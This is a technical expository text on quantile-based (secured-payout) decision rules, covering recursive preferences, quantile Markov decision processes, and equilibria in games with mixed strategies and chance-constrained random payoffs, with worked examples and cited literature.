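The main drawback of recursive preferences is that α no longer describes the probability of reaching any particular total. Suppose an agent with α = 0.6 must win ten successive draws, each with a 0.7 chance, to get a prize of 100. If the agent values one stage at a time, it would treat the prize as worth 100 (ignoring discounting), although the chance of getting it is under 3%. If the agent learned the result all at once, it would value the same prize at 0. A seller could therefore raise the price of a lottery ticket by splitting the draw into stages.

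With long investments, the error usually goes the other way. Suppose an asset multiplies the investor's money each year by a factor that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.95 and 1.15. At α = 0.9 the secured factor is 0.97. An investor who puts in 100 for ten years and works backwards in effect plans for ten bad years in a row, and values the result at 100 × 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 74. But if the years are independent, good years offset bad ones, and the total reached with probability 0.9 is about 128.

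Recursive preferences also need cardinal utility, because the agent adds up utilities from different periods. De Castro and Galvao accept that this sum looks cardinal, but they derive it from conditions on how the agent ranks plans over time. One condition is that a plan that is better in every state of the world must be better overall.

The model separates two attitudes that standard expected utility combines. The curvature of u shows how willing the agent is to move consumption between periods, and α shows how cautious the agent is about risk. When de Castro and Galvao fitted the model to data on consumption and asset returns, higher values of α went with more patience and less willingness to move consumption between periods.

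de Castro, Galvao and Nunes (2024), in *Dynamic economics with quantile preferences*, extend the model to cases in which chance, as well as the agent's choice, determines the next state, such as an investor's wealth after a random return. They derive exact formulas for how much such an agent saves, and apply the model to a worker deciding whether to accept a job offer.

### Planning for the total

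The other response is to keep the total as the goal and look for the best plan. The usual setting is a Markov decision process, in which an agent repeatedly observes the current state and picks an action. The action determines a reward and the probabilities of the next state. Gilbert and colleagues use the binary search over payouts described earlier to find the plan with the highest secured total.

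Options A (a sure 40) and B (100 with probability 0.6, otherwise 20) illustrate such a plan. Suppose an agent with α = 0.75 chooses between them twice and cares about the sum. In a single choice, this agent takes A. Over two rounds, the best plan is to start with B. If B pays 100, the agent switches to A and ends with 140. If B pays 20, the agent takes B again and ends with 120 or 40. The total is at least 120 with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84, so the plan secures 120, compared with 80 for taking A twice.

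The right choice in the second round depends on what the agent has won so far. Gilbert and colleagues prove that at least one best plan uses only the current state and the running total, and never picks an action at random.

The plan is hard to stick to. After a first payoff of 20, A would secure a total of 60 and B would secure 40, so an agent who applies the confidence rule again at that point takes A.

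| How the agent chooses | Actions | Secured total at α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the best plan and keeps to it | B, then A after 100 or B after 20 | 120 |
| Makes the same plan but chooses afresh in round two | B, then A | 60 |
| Foresees the fresh choice | A, then A | 80 |
| Has recursive preferences (no discounting) | A, then A | 80 |

The agent who makes the best plan and then abandons it does worst. Gilbert and colleagues therefore adopt what philosophers call resolute choice, in which the agent picks a plan at the start and sticks to it. They also mention a compromise plan that balances how well it does from each stage onwards, but leave it for later work. Armstrong's agent, who chooses one policy for life, must also stick to its initial choice.

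*Portfolio Selection under Median and Quantile Maximization* (2020) instead takes the approach in the third row. It looks for a strategy that an investor who cares about a quantile of final wealth will never want to abandon. This makes the plan credible, but in the example the agent gives up 40 of the 120.

Resolute choice keeps the original meaning of α but leads to some strange behaviour. An agent that has fallen behind its target must take gambles it would otherwise refuse. Once it can no longer reach the target, it has no reason to avoid further losses, which was also the commenter's complaint about the median.

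Li, Zhong and Brandeau (2017), in *Quantile Markov Decision Processes*, offer another way to understand the plan. The agent starts with a permitted chance of falling short, 1 − α, and divides it among the possible results of the first round, much as the doctor in the X-ray example gave each patient a different confidence level. In the example, this chance is 0.25. The agent uses none of it after a payoff of 100, so the confidence level there rises to 1. A payoff of 20 has probability 0.4, so after it the agent is allowed to fall short with probability 0.25/0.4 = 0.625, and the confidence level can drop to 0.375. At these levels, the agent picks A after 100 and B after 20, as planned.

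So an agent who updates α as results come in no longer wants to abandon the plan. By the same calculation, an agent in the earlier two-stage gamble who wants 60% confidence overall and has a 0.7 chance of reaching the second stage must use a level of 0.6/0.7 ≈ 0.86 on arrival, and at that level it takes the sure 40. The method computes the best plan for every starting α in one pass, and Li and colleagues apply it to deciding when patients with HIV should start treatment.

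*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) corrects an error in this method concerning ties. Li and colleagues stated their calculation for the lower quantile, but it is correct for the upper quantile, which is the secured payout.

Hau and colleagues show that a similar and widely used method fails for expected shortfall. In their counterexample, the agent is equally likely to start in either of two states. One pays 10. In the other, the agent chooses between a sure 0 and a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.6 and loses 50 otherwise. Across both states, the worst half of outcomes averages −14 if the agent gambles and 0 if it takes the sure 0. The best possible value is therefore 0, but the method gives 4.

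Dividing up the risk from stage to stage works for the secured payout but not for expected shortfall. Expected shortfall is an average under the worst allowed change to the probabilities, and dividing up the risk in effect lets the agent see that change before acting. With a secured payout, the agent itself chooses how to divide the permitted chance of falling short, so there is no choice made against it to see in advance. An agent can still optimise expected shortfall by keeping track of the running total.

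Xia and Pan (2025), in *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion*, give a simpler method that improves a plan step by step. The agent starts with any plan, finds its secured total, and looks for the plan most likely to exceed that total. If its probability of doing so is above α, the new plan secures more, and the agent repeats the process with it. Otherwise, the current plan is the best.

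In the example with A and B, the agent might start with the plan of taking A twice, which secures 80. The plan most likely to exceed 80 starts with B and takes B again after a 20. It succeeds with probability 0.84, which is above 0.75, and secures 120. No plan has more than a 0.6 chance of exceeding 120, so the agent stops searching. In Xia and Pan's tests, this procedure took less computing than the method of Li and colleagues. Xia and Pan also use it for systems that run indefinitely, such as a local power grid with renewable energy, where the aim is to secure a high reward in a typical period rather than a high total.

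## Games in which the risk comes from the players' own randomising

In a game, each player's payoff depends on the other players' choices as well as their own. Players may use mixed strategies, choosing among actions at random with set probabilities, so payoffs can be uncertain even when the rules involve no chance. In the games below, every combination of actions has a fixed payoff, so all the risk comes from this randomising.

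In matching pennies, for example, two players each show heads or tails. The first player wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 if they do not. A player who always shows heads will lose to anyone who notices, but one who tosses the coin wins half the time, whatever the opponent does.

### Two meanings of maximin

Maximin can refer to realised payoffs or to expected payoffs. In the first sense, it ranks choices by the worst payoff that could actually occur, as the confidence rule does at α = 1. Rostek (2006) uses the term this way in *Reasoning in Strategic and Non-Strategic Interactions*. In matching pennies, the worst realised payoff is −1 for heads, for tails and for any mixture of the two, so the player has no reason to prefer one to another.

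The second sense comes from John von Neumann's work of 1928. The player chooses a mixed strategy p, the opponent replies with the mixed strategy q that is worst for the player, and the player maximises the expected payoff that results:

max over p of min over q of E(X)

In matching pennies, mixing heads and tails evenly gives an expected payoff of 0 against any opponent, while any other mixture gives a negative expected payoff against some opponent. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* works through this game and also gets a value of 0.

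A player using von Neumann's maximin prepares for the opponent's most damaging choice but is risk-neutral about their own randomising, judging it only by its expected payout. Maximin is therefore already partly an expected-value rule.

Matching pennies is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Von Neumann proved that in such a game the highest expected payoff one player can guarantee equals the lowest that the other can hold them to. This amount is called the value of the game. As *A Generalization of von Neumann's Reduction from the Assignment Problem* (2024) explains, two strategies that achieve this value, one for each player, are best replies to each other. They therefore form a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

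### The payout a player can guarantee

A player who follows the confidence rule can similarly look for the highest payout that some mixed strategy reaches with probability α, whatever the opponent does. The player can find it by testing one target payout at a time.

For a target u, replace every payoff in the game by 1 if it is at least u and by 0 otherwise. The expected payoff in this new game is the probability of reaching u in the original one. Its value, v(u), is therefore the highest probability of reaching u that the player can guarantee. A linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, finds it:

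maximise v

subject to, for each of the opponent's actions, P(X ≥ u) ≥ v

The player chooses v and the probabilities of its own actions, which must add up to 1. It only needs to check the opponent's single actions, because the probability under a mixture is an average of the probabilities under the single actions and so cannot be lower than the lowest of them.

The guaranteed secured payout is the largest u for which v(u) ≥ α. Only payoffs that appear in the game need checking, and v(u) never rises as u rises, so a binary search over those payoffs finds it. A game with 100 actions for each player has at most 10,000 different payoffs, so the search solves at most 14 linear programs.

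Cassidy, Field and Kirby use this reduction in *Solution of a Satisficing Model for Random Payoff Games*, where the payoffs are also random. They fix a payoff level, use a linear program to maximise the confidence of reaching it, and look for the level at which that maximum equals the required confidence. When the payoffs are fixed, v(u) falls in steps and may never equal α, so the player takes the largest u for which v(u) is at least α.

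### Two worked games

In rock–paper–scissors, suppose a win is worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Each action beats one of the opponent's three actions and ties with another.

| Target | Probability the player can guarantee | Best payout to guarantee when α is |
|---|---|---|
| Win | 1/3 | up to 1/3 |
| Tie or better | 2/3 | above 1/3, up to 2/3 |
| Loss or better | 1 | above 2/3 |

Playing each action a third of the time achieves all three probabilities. It is also the expected-value strategy, for which *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* (2020) reports a value of 0. So in this game the confidence rule and expected value can lead to the same behaviour at every α, although they assign different values to the result.

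They come apart in a less symmetric game. The table shows what the row player receives from the column player.

| | Column one | Column two |
|---|---|---|
| Row one | 4 | 0 |
| Row two | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the row player uses row one with probability p. The expected payoff is 4p against column one and 1 − p against column two. The row player maximises the lower of these by making them equal, at p = 0.2, so the value of the game is 0.8.

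Under the confidence rule with a target of u = 1, payouts of 4 and 1 both meet the target, so the player reaches it with probability p against column one and 1 − p against column two. The best choice is p = 0.5, which guarantees a probability of 0.5. With u = 4, the player cannot reach the target against column two. The guaranteed secured payout is therefore 1 for α up to 0.5 and 0 above that.

| Probability of row one | Worst expected payoff | Guaranteed secured payout at α = 0.5 |
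|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the 4 were 400, a player maximising the worst expected payoff would use row one only once in 401 plays, because even a small chance of 400 would deter the opponent from column one. Under the confidence rule, the player would still use row one half the time, since 400 and 4 both count only as reaching the target.

At α = 1 the guarantee is the best worst realised payoff, as in single choices. For a player with m actions, the guarantee at any α up to 1/m is what the player would get by seeing the opponent's action first, if the opponent chose the action that made this as low as possible. The player can secure this by using each action with probability 1/m, which gives at least that chance of playing the best reply to whatever the opponent does. In the uneven game this payoff is 1, while the best payoff in the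 game is 4. Unlike in single choices, the guarantee does not approach the best payoff as α approaches 0, because lowering α allows more risk from the player's own randomising but not from the opponent's choice. The expected-value guarantee always lies between the guarantees at low α and at α = 1, but as the 0.8 shows, it need not equal the guarantee at any α.

### Secured payouts need not sum to zero

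In matching pennies with even mixing, each player wins 1 with probability 0.5 and loses 1 otherwise. If the required confidence α is 0.6, a 0.5 chance of winning is too low, so both players secure −1. If α is 0.5, the chance is just high enough, and both secure +1. The actual payouts always sum to zero, but the secured payouts sum to −2 in the first case and +2 in the second.

If both players have the same α and it is above 0.5, their secured payouts in a zero-sum game cannot add up to more than zero. Each player reaches its secured payout with probability above one half, so in some plays both reach theirs, and the payouts in any play sum to zero. If α is 0.5 or lower, the sum of the secured payouts cannot be negative. The row player gets more than its secured payout u with probability below α, so the column player gets −u or better with probability above 1 − α, and 1 − α is at least α.

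An opponent who maximises its own secured payout may therefore not minimise the player's. Suppose both players in the uneven game have α = 0.5, the row player always uses row one, and the column player uses each column half the time. The row player receives 4 with probability 0.5, so it secures 4. The column player pays nothing with probability 0.5, so it secures 0, its best possible result. Neither can secure more by changing strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The column player could leave the row player with nothing by always using column two, but it has no reason to, since its own secured payout would still be 0.

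The row player's guarantee in this game is only 1. When players use expected values, the guarantee in a zero-sum game always equals the equilibrium payoff. Under the confidence rule, the guarantee is the secured payout a player can count on against an opponent who is trying to lower it, and an equilibrium may give the player more.

### Mixing against a fixed opponent

A player who knows the opponent's strategy cannot gain by randomising. Suppose the player uses its actions with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. The mixture reaches a payout u with probability

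P(X ≥ u) = p₁P₁(X ≥ u) + p₂P₂(X ≥ u) + …

where P₁ is the probability under the first action, and so on. If this average is at least α, at least one of the probabilities in it must be too. Some action in the mixture therefore secures u by itself, and no mixture can secure more than its best action. By the same reasoning, no mixture can secure less than its worst action, because if every action reaches u with probability at least α, so does the average.

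Mixing benefits a player only by stopping the opponent from predicting and exploiting their choice. But a player is also willing to mix equally good actions, since the mixture secures the same payout as each of them. This willingness affects whether an equilibrium exists.

In 1950 John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium, possibly in mixed strategies, if the players maximise expected utility. The usual proof requires that any mixture of best replies is also a best reply, and that a small change in the opponent's strategy does not make the player's best replies jump. The confidence rule satisfies the first condition, because if several strategies each reach a given payout with probability at least α, so does any mixture of them.

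It violates the second. In the uneven game at α = 0.5, if the column player uses column one with probability 0.5, the row player's only best reply is to use row one every time, which secures 4. If that probability drops to 0.499, the row player can secure at most 1, and only by using row one no more than half the time. The expected payoff of row one, however, falls only from 2 to 1.996.

Because of this jump, the usual proof that an equilibrium exists does not apply, but some games still have one. The uneven game has one at α = 0.5, as shown above. In matching pennies and rock–paper–scissors, both players mixing evenly is an equilibrium at every α, since neither can change the probability of any payoff by deviating.

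### Games without an equilibrium

Economists had already found that equilibria can disappear when players do not maximise expected utility. In *Equilibrium without Independence*, Crawford (1990) considers games like the uneven one, with positive payoffs a and b on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. At least one player dislikes randomising, and would rather have either of two different, equally good gambles than toss a coin between them.

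No pair of single actions is an equilibrium, because one player always wants to switch. Crawford's players strictly prefer any improvement in their chances, so they reply to a single action with a single action. An equilibrium would therefore need both players to randomise, but the player who dislikes randomising refuses. If a and b differ, the game has no equilibrium.

When a equals b, even mixing is an equilibrium again, because neither player can affect the distribution of payoffs. Crawford cites a result by von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern that a zero-sum game has an equilibrium of this kind only if each payoff appears equally often in every row and equally often in every column, a condition few games meet.

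Crawford's argument does not cover the confidence rule. A player who follows the rule is willing to mix equally good actions, and may reply to a single action with a mixture. Against column one, for instance, using row one half the time secures a payout of 4 at α = 0.5, as good as using it every time.

Fiat and Papadimitriou (2010), in *When the Players Are Not Expectation Maximizers*, consider six ways a player might value a gamble. One is the secured payout, which they call the player's "almost certain bottom line". Another is the target-probability rule. When the target is fixed, this rule is a special case of expected utility, so Nash's theorem still applies.

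Fiat and Papadimitriou's main negative result concerns players whose valuation is strictly convex in the probabilities, meaning that they value a mixture of different gambles at less than the average of its parts. In almost all games, such players never mix in equilibrium. About 37% of large random games have no equilibrium in single actions, so between such players those games would have no equilibrium at all. The secured payout is not strictly convex, so this theorem does not cover it. They nevertheless write that some games between confidence-rule players have no equilibrium, but give no example.

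It is possible to construct one for α = 1. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 4, 1 | 0, 4 |
| Bottom | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

At α = 1 each player looks only at the worst payoff that has a positive probability. If the row player mixes, the column player always plays left, because any use of right risks a payoff of 0. But against left, top secures 4 and a mixture only 1, so the row player would not mix. If the column player mixes, the row player always plays bottom. Against bottom, left secures 1 and a mixture only 0, so the column player would not mix either. Only the four pairs of single actions remain, and in each of them one player wants to switch.

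The same game does have an equilibrium at any α strictly between 0 and 1. At α = 0.9, for example, the row player can play top and the column player left, each with probability 0.89. Both then secure 1, and neither can secure 4 because the other player is too unlikely to choose the action needed for it.

An equilibrium can also fail to exist at a lower α. Suppose a hider with α = 2/3 picks one of three places and a seeker searches one. The hider earns 3, 2 or 1 for escaping in the first, second or third place, and 0 if found. The seeker maximises expected value and earns 1 for finding the hider in either of the first two places and 1.2 in the third.

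- If the seeker searches the first place at most a third of the time, the hider can secure 3, but only by hiding there at least two-thirds of the time. The seeker should then always search there, so this cannot be an equilibrium.
- The seeker must therefore search the first place more than a third of the time. This is worthwhile only if the hider uses that place with probability at least 6/17.
- Some place is always searched at most a third of the time, so the hider can escape with probability 2/3 and must do so in equilibrium. Given the 6/17, this requires the seeker to search the third place at least a third of the time.
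- That leaves less than a third for the second place, so the hider could secure 2 by hiding there. But a hider whose choices keep the seeker willing to search the first and third places earns 2 or more with probability below 10/17, which is not enough.

The game does have an equilibrium if the hider's α is 0.66 or 0.67. So in both of these examples a small change in α restores an equilibrium, whereas for players who dislike randomising, a small change in the payoffs usually does not.

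Fiat and Papadimitriou also claim that, for several of their valuations, including the secured payout, determining whether a two-player game has an equilibrium is NP-complete, and so probably infeasible for large games. Mavronicolas and Monien (2018), in *The Complexity of Equilibria for Risk-Modeling Valuations*, report that the proof is flawed and that Fiat and Papadimitriou acknowledge "gaps and errors" but believe they can fix them. Mavronicolas and Monien prove that the problem is hard for players who minimise expected cost plus a measure of risk such as the variance, but they don't prove this for quantiles.

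Another obstacle to extending the original proof to the confidence rule is that the proof requires even mixing to be the only equilibrium of a generalised rock–paper–scissors game. At α = 0.5, ordinary rock–paper–scissors has many equilibria, because when both players mix nearly evenly, each reaches at least a tie with that confidence and neither can reach a win by changing strategy.

### Leaving the randomising to someone else

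Crawford's remedy is to reinterpret the probabilities as each player's beliefs about what the other will do. In an equilibrium in beliefs, each player expects the other to choose some best reply, and neither needs to randomise.

Suppose both players in the uneven game value a gamble at its mean minus a tenth of its variance. They dislike randomising, so the game has no Nash equilibrium. But the row player is indifferent between rows one and two if they think column one has a probability of about 0.26, and the column player is indifferent between the two columns if they think row one has a probability of about 0.16. Each player can then pick an action without randomising, and neither player's beliefs conflict with the other's reasons for choosing.

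Crawford proves that every finite game has an equilibrium in beliefs if the players' preferences are continuous. Preferences under the confidence rule are not continuous, so the theorem does not apply. Under the rule, a mixture of best replies is itself a best reply, so every equilibrium in beliefs is also a Nash equilibrium. The two games above have no Nash equilibrium, so they have no equilibrium in beliefs either.

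In *Private and Third-Party Randomization in Risk-Sensitive Equilibrium Concepts*, Brautbar, Kearns and Syed (2010) let a third party do the randomising. The third party draws a combination of actions and privately tells each player which action to take. The result is a correlated equilibrium if neither player ever wants to disobey. Brautbar et al. prove that one always exists when preferences are continuous and convex, because a player who only follows a recommendation adds no randomness. They also show that if players instead randomise privately and trade off mean against variance, a two-player game with payoffs drawn from a continuous distribution has, with probability 1, no mixed equilibrium.

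Both theorems assume continuity, so neither covers the confidence rule. The accompanying example, the game of Chicken, still shows how recommendations could work for cautious players. Two drivers head towards each other. Each receives 6 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver receives 2 and the other receives 7. A third party tells both to swerve with probability 3/5, only the first with probability 1/5, and only the second with probability 1/5.

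A driver told to swerve knows that the other driver will also swerve with probability 0.75. If α is at most 0.75, driving on secures 7 and swerving secures 6, so the driver disobeys. If α is higher, driving on secures 0 and swerving secures 2, so the driver obeys. A driver told to drive on knows that the other driver will swerve, and obeys at any α. The recommendations therefore form a correlated equilibrium for two players who use the confidence rule only if both have an α above 0.75.

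### Actions a player can justify

An equilibrium requires each player to be right about the other's strategy. Rostek's thesis examines which actions a player using the confidence rule could choose without this requirement, given some belief about what the other will do. These actions depend on α. A more cautious player can justify every action that a less cautious one can, and sometimes others.

In one of Rostek's games, both players have the same three actions. These are the row player's payoffs:

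| | Column one | Column two | Column three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row one | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Row two | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Row three | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Row three is the best choice only if neither of the other rows pays at least 2 with probability α or more. Row one falls short if the combined probability of columns one and three is below α, and row two falls short if the combined probability of columns one and two is below α. These two probabilities add up to at least 1, so both can be below α only if α is above 0.5. With α = 0.6, a player who thinks columns two and three each have a probability of 0.5 will choose row three. A player who maximises the expected payoff never chooses row three, because for any belief at least one of the first two rows has an expected payoff above 3.

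An observer who sees a confidence-rule player choose row three can therefore infer that the player's α is above 0.5 (or exactly 0.5, under Rostek's convention for ties). To reason about each other this way, each player needs to know the other's α and how the other ranks the outcomes. They do not need to know each other's utility functions, as expected-utility players would.

### Choosing the action most likely to pay most

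Yekkehkhany, Murray and Nagi (2020), in *Risk-Averse Equilibrium for Games*, also want a rule for players who meet only once or a few times and cannot rely on averages. Under their rule, a player chooses the action most likely to pay more than all the player's other actions in a single play. They prove that every finite game has an equilibrium under this rule. The usual proof fails for the confidence rule, but theirs works for this one because the probabilities being compared change smoothly with the opponent's strategy, and the player may mix freely among the actions tied for best.

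In the uneven game, row one gives a higher payoff than row two whenever the column player uses column one. The row player therefore prefers row one if column one has a probability above 0.5. Similarly, the column player prefers column one if row two has a probability above 0.5. In equilibrium, both players mix evenly, whether the largest payoff is 4 or 400.

Yekkehkhany and colleagues call their rule risk-averse, but it has no setting for caution and can favour large risks. Given a choice between a sure 100 and a 60% chance of 101 with nothing otherwise, a player following their rule takes the gamble. The confidence rule at α = 0.9 selects the sure 100.

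Choosing the action that is more likely to pay more can lead a player to select a stochastically dominated action. Suppose the opponent is equally likely to take any of three actions, against which the player's first action pays 4, 6 and 2 and the second pays 3, 5 and 7. The first pays more in two cases out of three, so the player chooses it. But in ascending order its payoffs are 2, 4 and 6, each 1 less than the corresponding payoff of the second action. The payout reached with confidence α is therefore exactly 1 higher for the second action at every α, so a player who follows the confidence rule always chooses the second.

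## Games whose payoffs are random

An electricity company's profit depends on how much its rivals produce, the wind, and how much power people use, so even if every company kept to a fixed plan, none could know its profit in advance. Singh and colleagues use such markets to motivate chance-constrained games, in which payoffs are random and each player values a strategy by its secured payout.

### The chance-constrained game

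Each player i has a finite list of actions and a confidence level αᵢ. If the players take the combination of actions a, player i receives a random payoff rᵢ(a). Each player assigns their own actions weights that add up to 1. The strategy profile, which consists of all the players' weights, is written τ here, although τ stood for a quantile earlier.

The weight of a combination, τ(a), is the product of the weights that the players put on their own actions in it. Player i's payoff from the whole profile is the weighted sum

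rᵢ(τ) = Σ τ(a) rᵢ(a)

and the player values the profile at the secured payout of that sum:

uᵢ(τ) = sup{u : P(rᵢ(τ) ≥ u) ≥ αᵢ}

Suppose player i's payoffs are independent and normal, with means μᵢ(a) and standard deviations σᵢ(a). A weighted sum of independent normal variables is also normal. Its mean and variance are

M = Σ τ(a) μᵢ(a) and s² = Σ τ(a)² σᵢ(a)²

so the formula for a single normal payoff gives

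uᵢ(τ) = M + Φ⁻¹(1 − αᵢ) s

For αᵢ above 0.5, Φ⁻¹(1 − αᵢ) is negative, so the player subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean.

Matching pennies becomes a game with random payoffs if each of the four combinations gets its own independent normal shock, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which the second player pays to the first. If both players put equal weight on heads and tails, each combination has a weight of 1/4. The mean is then 0 and the variance is 4 × (1/4)² = 1/4, so the standard deviation is 0.5. At α = 0.9 each player secures −1.28 × 0.5 ≈ −0.64. If only the first player switches to always playing heads, the mean is still 0, but the standard deviation rises to 0.71 and the first player secures only −0.91.

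### Why an equilibrium exists

The standard deviation s is the length of the vector whose entries are τ(a)σᵢ(a). If a player averages two strategies while the others keep theirs, the new vector is the average of the two old ones, so its length is at most the average of their lengths. For example, an even split between independent payoffs with standard deviations of 10 and 2 has a standard deviation of about 5.1, below the average of 6. The mean of the split is the average of the two means. So if α is at least 0.5, the secured payout is concave in the player's own strategy, meaning that an average of two strategies secures at least the average of what they secure separately.

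Singh and colleagues combine this with a theorem by the mathematician Shizuo Kakutani. For any strategy profile, one can list each player's best replies to the others. A profile in which every player's strategy is on that player's own list is a Nash equilibrium. Kakutani's theorem guarantees that there is one if:

- the possible profiles form a closed, bounded and convex set, as weights that add up to 1 do;
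- every player always has a best reply, and any average of best replies is also a best reply;
- best replies never jump, so that if a series of profiles approaches a limit and the best replies to them approach a limit too, the second limit is a best reply to the first.

The secured payout changes continuously with the weights, so a best reply always exists. Continuity also means that a limit of best replies is a best reply to the limit of the other players' weights. The secured payout is concave in a player's own weights, so an average of best replies secures at least as much as they do and is also a best reply. With independent normal payoffs, the game therefore has an equilibrium whenever every player's α is at least 0.5.

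At α = 0.5 the standard deviation drops out of the formula, so the players maximise their expected payoffs, as in an ordinary game. Singh and colleagues state the theorem for values of α up to and including 1. At α = 1, however, the payout guaranteed by a normally distributed payoff is minus infinity whatever the players do. No player can then gain by changing strategy, so every profile is trivially an equilibrium.

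When the required confidence is below 0.5, a player adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the expected payoff and so prefers not to mix actions. Matching pennies with random shocks to the payoffs then has no equilibrium, because each player's best reply is always to play only heads or only tails, and when both do so, one of them wants to switch.

The theorem also holds for confidence levels below 0.5 if only one of a player's actions has random payoffs, because the secured payout is then a linear function of that player's weights. For levels above 0.5, it covers all elliptically symmetric distributions, a family of bell-shaped distributions that allows a player's payoffs to be correlated. The family includes the Cauchy distribution, so a chance-constrained game can have an equilibrium even when expected payoffs do not exist. *Nonlinear complementarity problems for n-player strategic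 chance-constrained games* rewrites the best-reply conditions for normal or Cauchy payoffs as a system of equations and inequalities that standard software can solve to find equilibria.

Achemine and Larbani (2022), in *Z-equilibrium in random bi-matrix games*, change both the rule and the equilibrium. Their two players follow the target-probability rule, each with their own target. In a Z-equilibrium, no other pair of strategies is better for one player without being worse for the other, and if either player deviates, the other has a reply that leaves the deviator no better off. With independent normal or Cauchy payoffs, a Z-equilibrium exists for any targets. In one example, the highest mean payoff is 4 for each player. Targets of 10 leave the players almost no chance of success, while targets of 3 and 2 give each player a 0.84 probability of success. The threat of a reply matters only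 if the game continues after a deviation, so Z-equilibrium suits repeated games best.

### Shares or a single draw

Singh and colleagues call the weights probabilities, but their formula uses them as shares. It averages the payoffs over all combinations and then takes the secured payout of that average. A player who draws one action at random receives only that action's payoff, and the secured payout can then be lower.

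Suppose the opponent's strategy is fixed and the player has two independent actions, the wide option (mean 10, standard deviation 10) and the narrow option (mean 8, standard deviation 2). At α = 0.9, the two readings give these results:

| Weight on the wide option | Secured if weights are shares | Secured if the player draws one action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.44 | 5.44 |
| 0.07 | 5.59 | 5.24 |
| 0.2 | 5.12 | 4.72 |
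| 0.5 | 2.47 | 1.56 |
| 1 | −2.82 | −2.82 |

If the weights are shares, the best reply puts about 7% on the wide option. This raises the mean by 0.14. It also slightly lowers the standard deviation, because the two payoffs vary independently and partly offset each other. If the player instead draws one action, the payoffs can't offset each other, and the player has a 7% chance of getting the wide option, whose payoff is below 5.44 about a third of the time.

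The two readings differ even when the payoffs are fixed. In ordinary matching pennies with equal weights on heads and tails, the average payoff is 0, so under Singh and colleagues' formula both players secure 0 at every α. If each player instead draws heads or tails at random, both secure −1 at any α above 0.5. Averaging removes the risk from the players' own randomising and leaves only the risk from random payoffs.

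Shares fit a player who can divide something, such as a company that splits its output between power stations. They also fit players who randomise many times while the unknown payoffs stay the same and who care about their average payoff, such as firms that bid every day of a season before anyone knows its fuel costs. If the payoffs instead change independently from day to day, their risk averages out as well, and the formula overstates it. A single draw fits a decision that a player makes once and cannot divide, such as whether to enter a market. Achemine and Larbani introduce mixed strategies as weights and add that these can also be probabilities, but they too average the payoffs first.

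If every payoff is normally distributed, a game with single draws has an equilibrium too. As in the last section, an average of best replies is itself a best reply. Because a normally distributed payoff can take any value, a small change in the probabilities changes the secured payout only slightly. This removes the jumps that left some fixed-payoff games without an equilibrium. Kakutani's theorem therefore applies at every α strictly between 0 and 1, including levels below 0.5.

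### Zero-sum games

In matching pennies with shocks, one player's gain is the other's loss, yet at α = 0.9 both players secure −0.64, so their secured payoffs do not sum to zero. Charnes, Kirby and Raike (1968), in *Chance-Constrained Games with Partially Controllable Strategies*, found a similar result in a zero-sum game where random disturbances alter each player's strategy before it takes effect. Each player commits to a strategy in advance and seeks the highest payoff that the strategy assures with a set probability. When Charnes, Kirby and Raike rewrote the game as an equivalent one without chance, the new game was not zero-sum.

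With normal payoffs, the first player secures M − z₁s and the second secures −M − z₂s, where z₁ and z₂ are the multipliers for their confidence levels. These amounts sum to −(z₁ + z₂)s, which is zero if the two confidence levels add up to 1, for example if a cautious player with α = 0.9 faces a bold one with α = 0.1.

Blau (1974), in *Random-Payoff Two-Person Zero-Sum Games*, looked for a counterpart to von Neumann's equal guarantees when payoffs are random. Blau set up two related problems for the players and showed that, under certain assumptions, the best values of the two problems correspond one to one, a relation Blau called "stochastic pseudoduality".

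The two players' guarantees need not be equal, even when their levels add up to 1. In matching pennies with shocks, suppose the first player has α = 0.9 and the second has α = 0.1. The first player can guarantee −0.91 by putting equal weight on both coins. The second can hold the first to −0.64 by doing the same, but can't guarantee anything lower. The bold second player could push the first player's payoff lower by playing a single coin, but the first player could exploit that choice if it were predictable.

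### Zero-sum games with several states

In a stochastic game, the players' actions affect both their current rewards and the next state. Osmani, Lisser and Singh (2025), in *Chance-constrained zero-sum discounted stochastic games*, study two-player games of this kind with random rewards. The total weights the reward for each state and pair of actions by the expected number of times that combination occurs, with later occurrences discounted. This averages over the players' randomising and the moves between states, as in the games above, so the quantile covers only the uncertainty about the rewards.

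The first player looks for the largest total that it can be sure of receiving with probability at least p, whatever the second does. The second looks for the smallest limit that it can keep the total within with probability at least 1 − p. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that when rewards are fixed, the two guarantees are equal, and each player needs only a stationary strategy, in which the probability of each action depends only on the current state.

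Osmani and colleagues computed both guarantees for games with three states and three actions per player. In one test, the rewards depended only on the state, a restriction the group dropped in a later talk, *Discounted zero-sum stochastic games with random rewards* (2025).

| First player's level (p) | State-only rewards: first player's guarantee | State-only rewards: second player's limit | General rewards: first player's guarantee | General rewards: second player's limit |
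|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | −2.412 | −2.405 | −0.748 | −0.043 |
| 0.6 | −3.091 | −3.090 | −3.106 | −2.031 |
| 0.7 | −4.550 | −4.549 | −7.878 | −7.553 |

The guarantees are nearly equal in the game with state-only rewards, but differ by up to 1.08 in the other game. These differences are upper limits on the true gaps, because the algorithms can stop at a strategy that is better than similar ones but not the best overall.

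Osmani and colleagues also give a small example meant to show how a gap could arise, but it doesn't produce one, so the tests are better evidence. The players stay in a state with a mean reward of 1 as long as their actions match, and otherwise move permanently to a state with a mean reward of 0. The players affect the total only through the probability of a match, and either player can fix that probability at one half by choosing each action with equal probability, so their guarantees are always equal. The formula in the slides hides this because it has pq where it should have 2pq.

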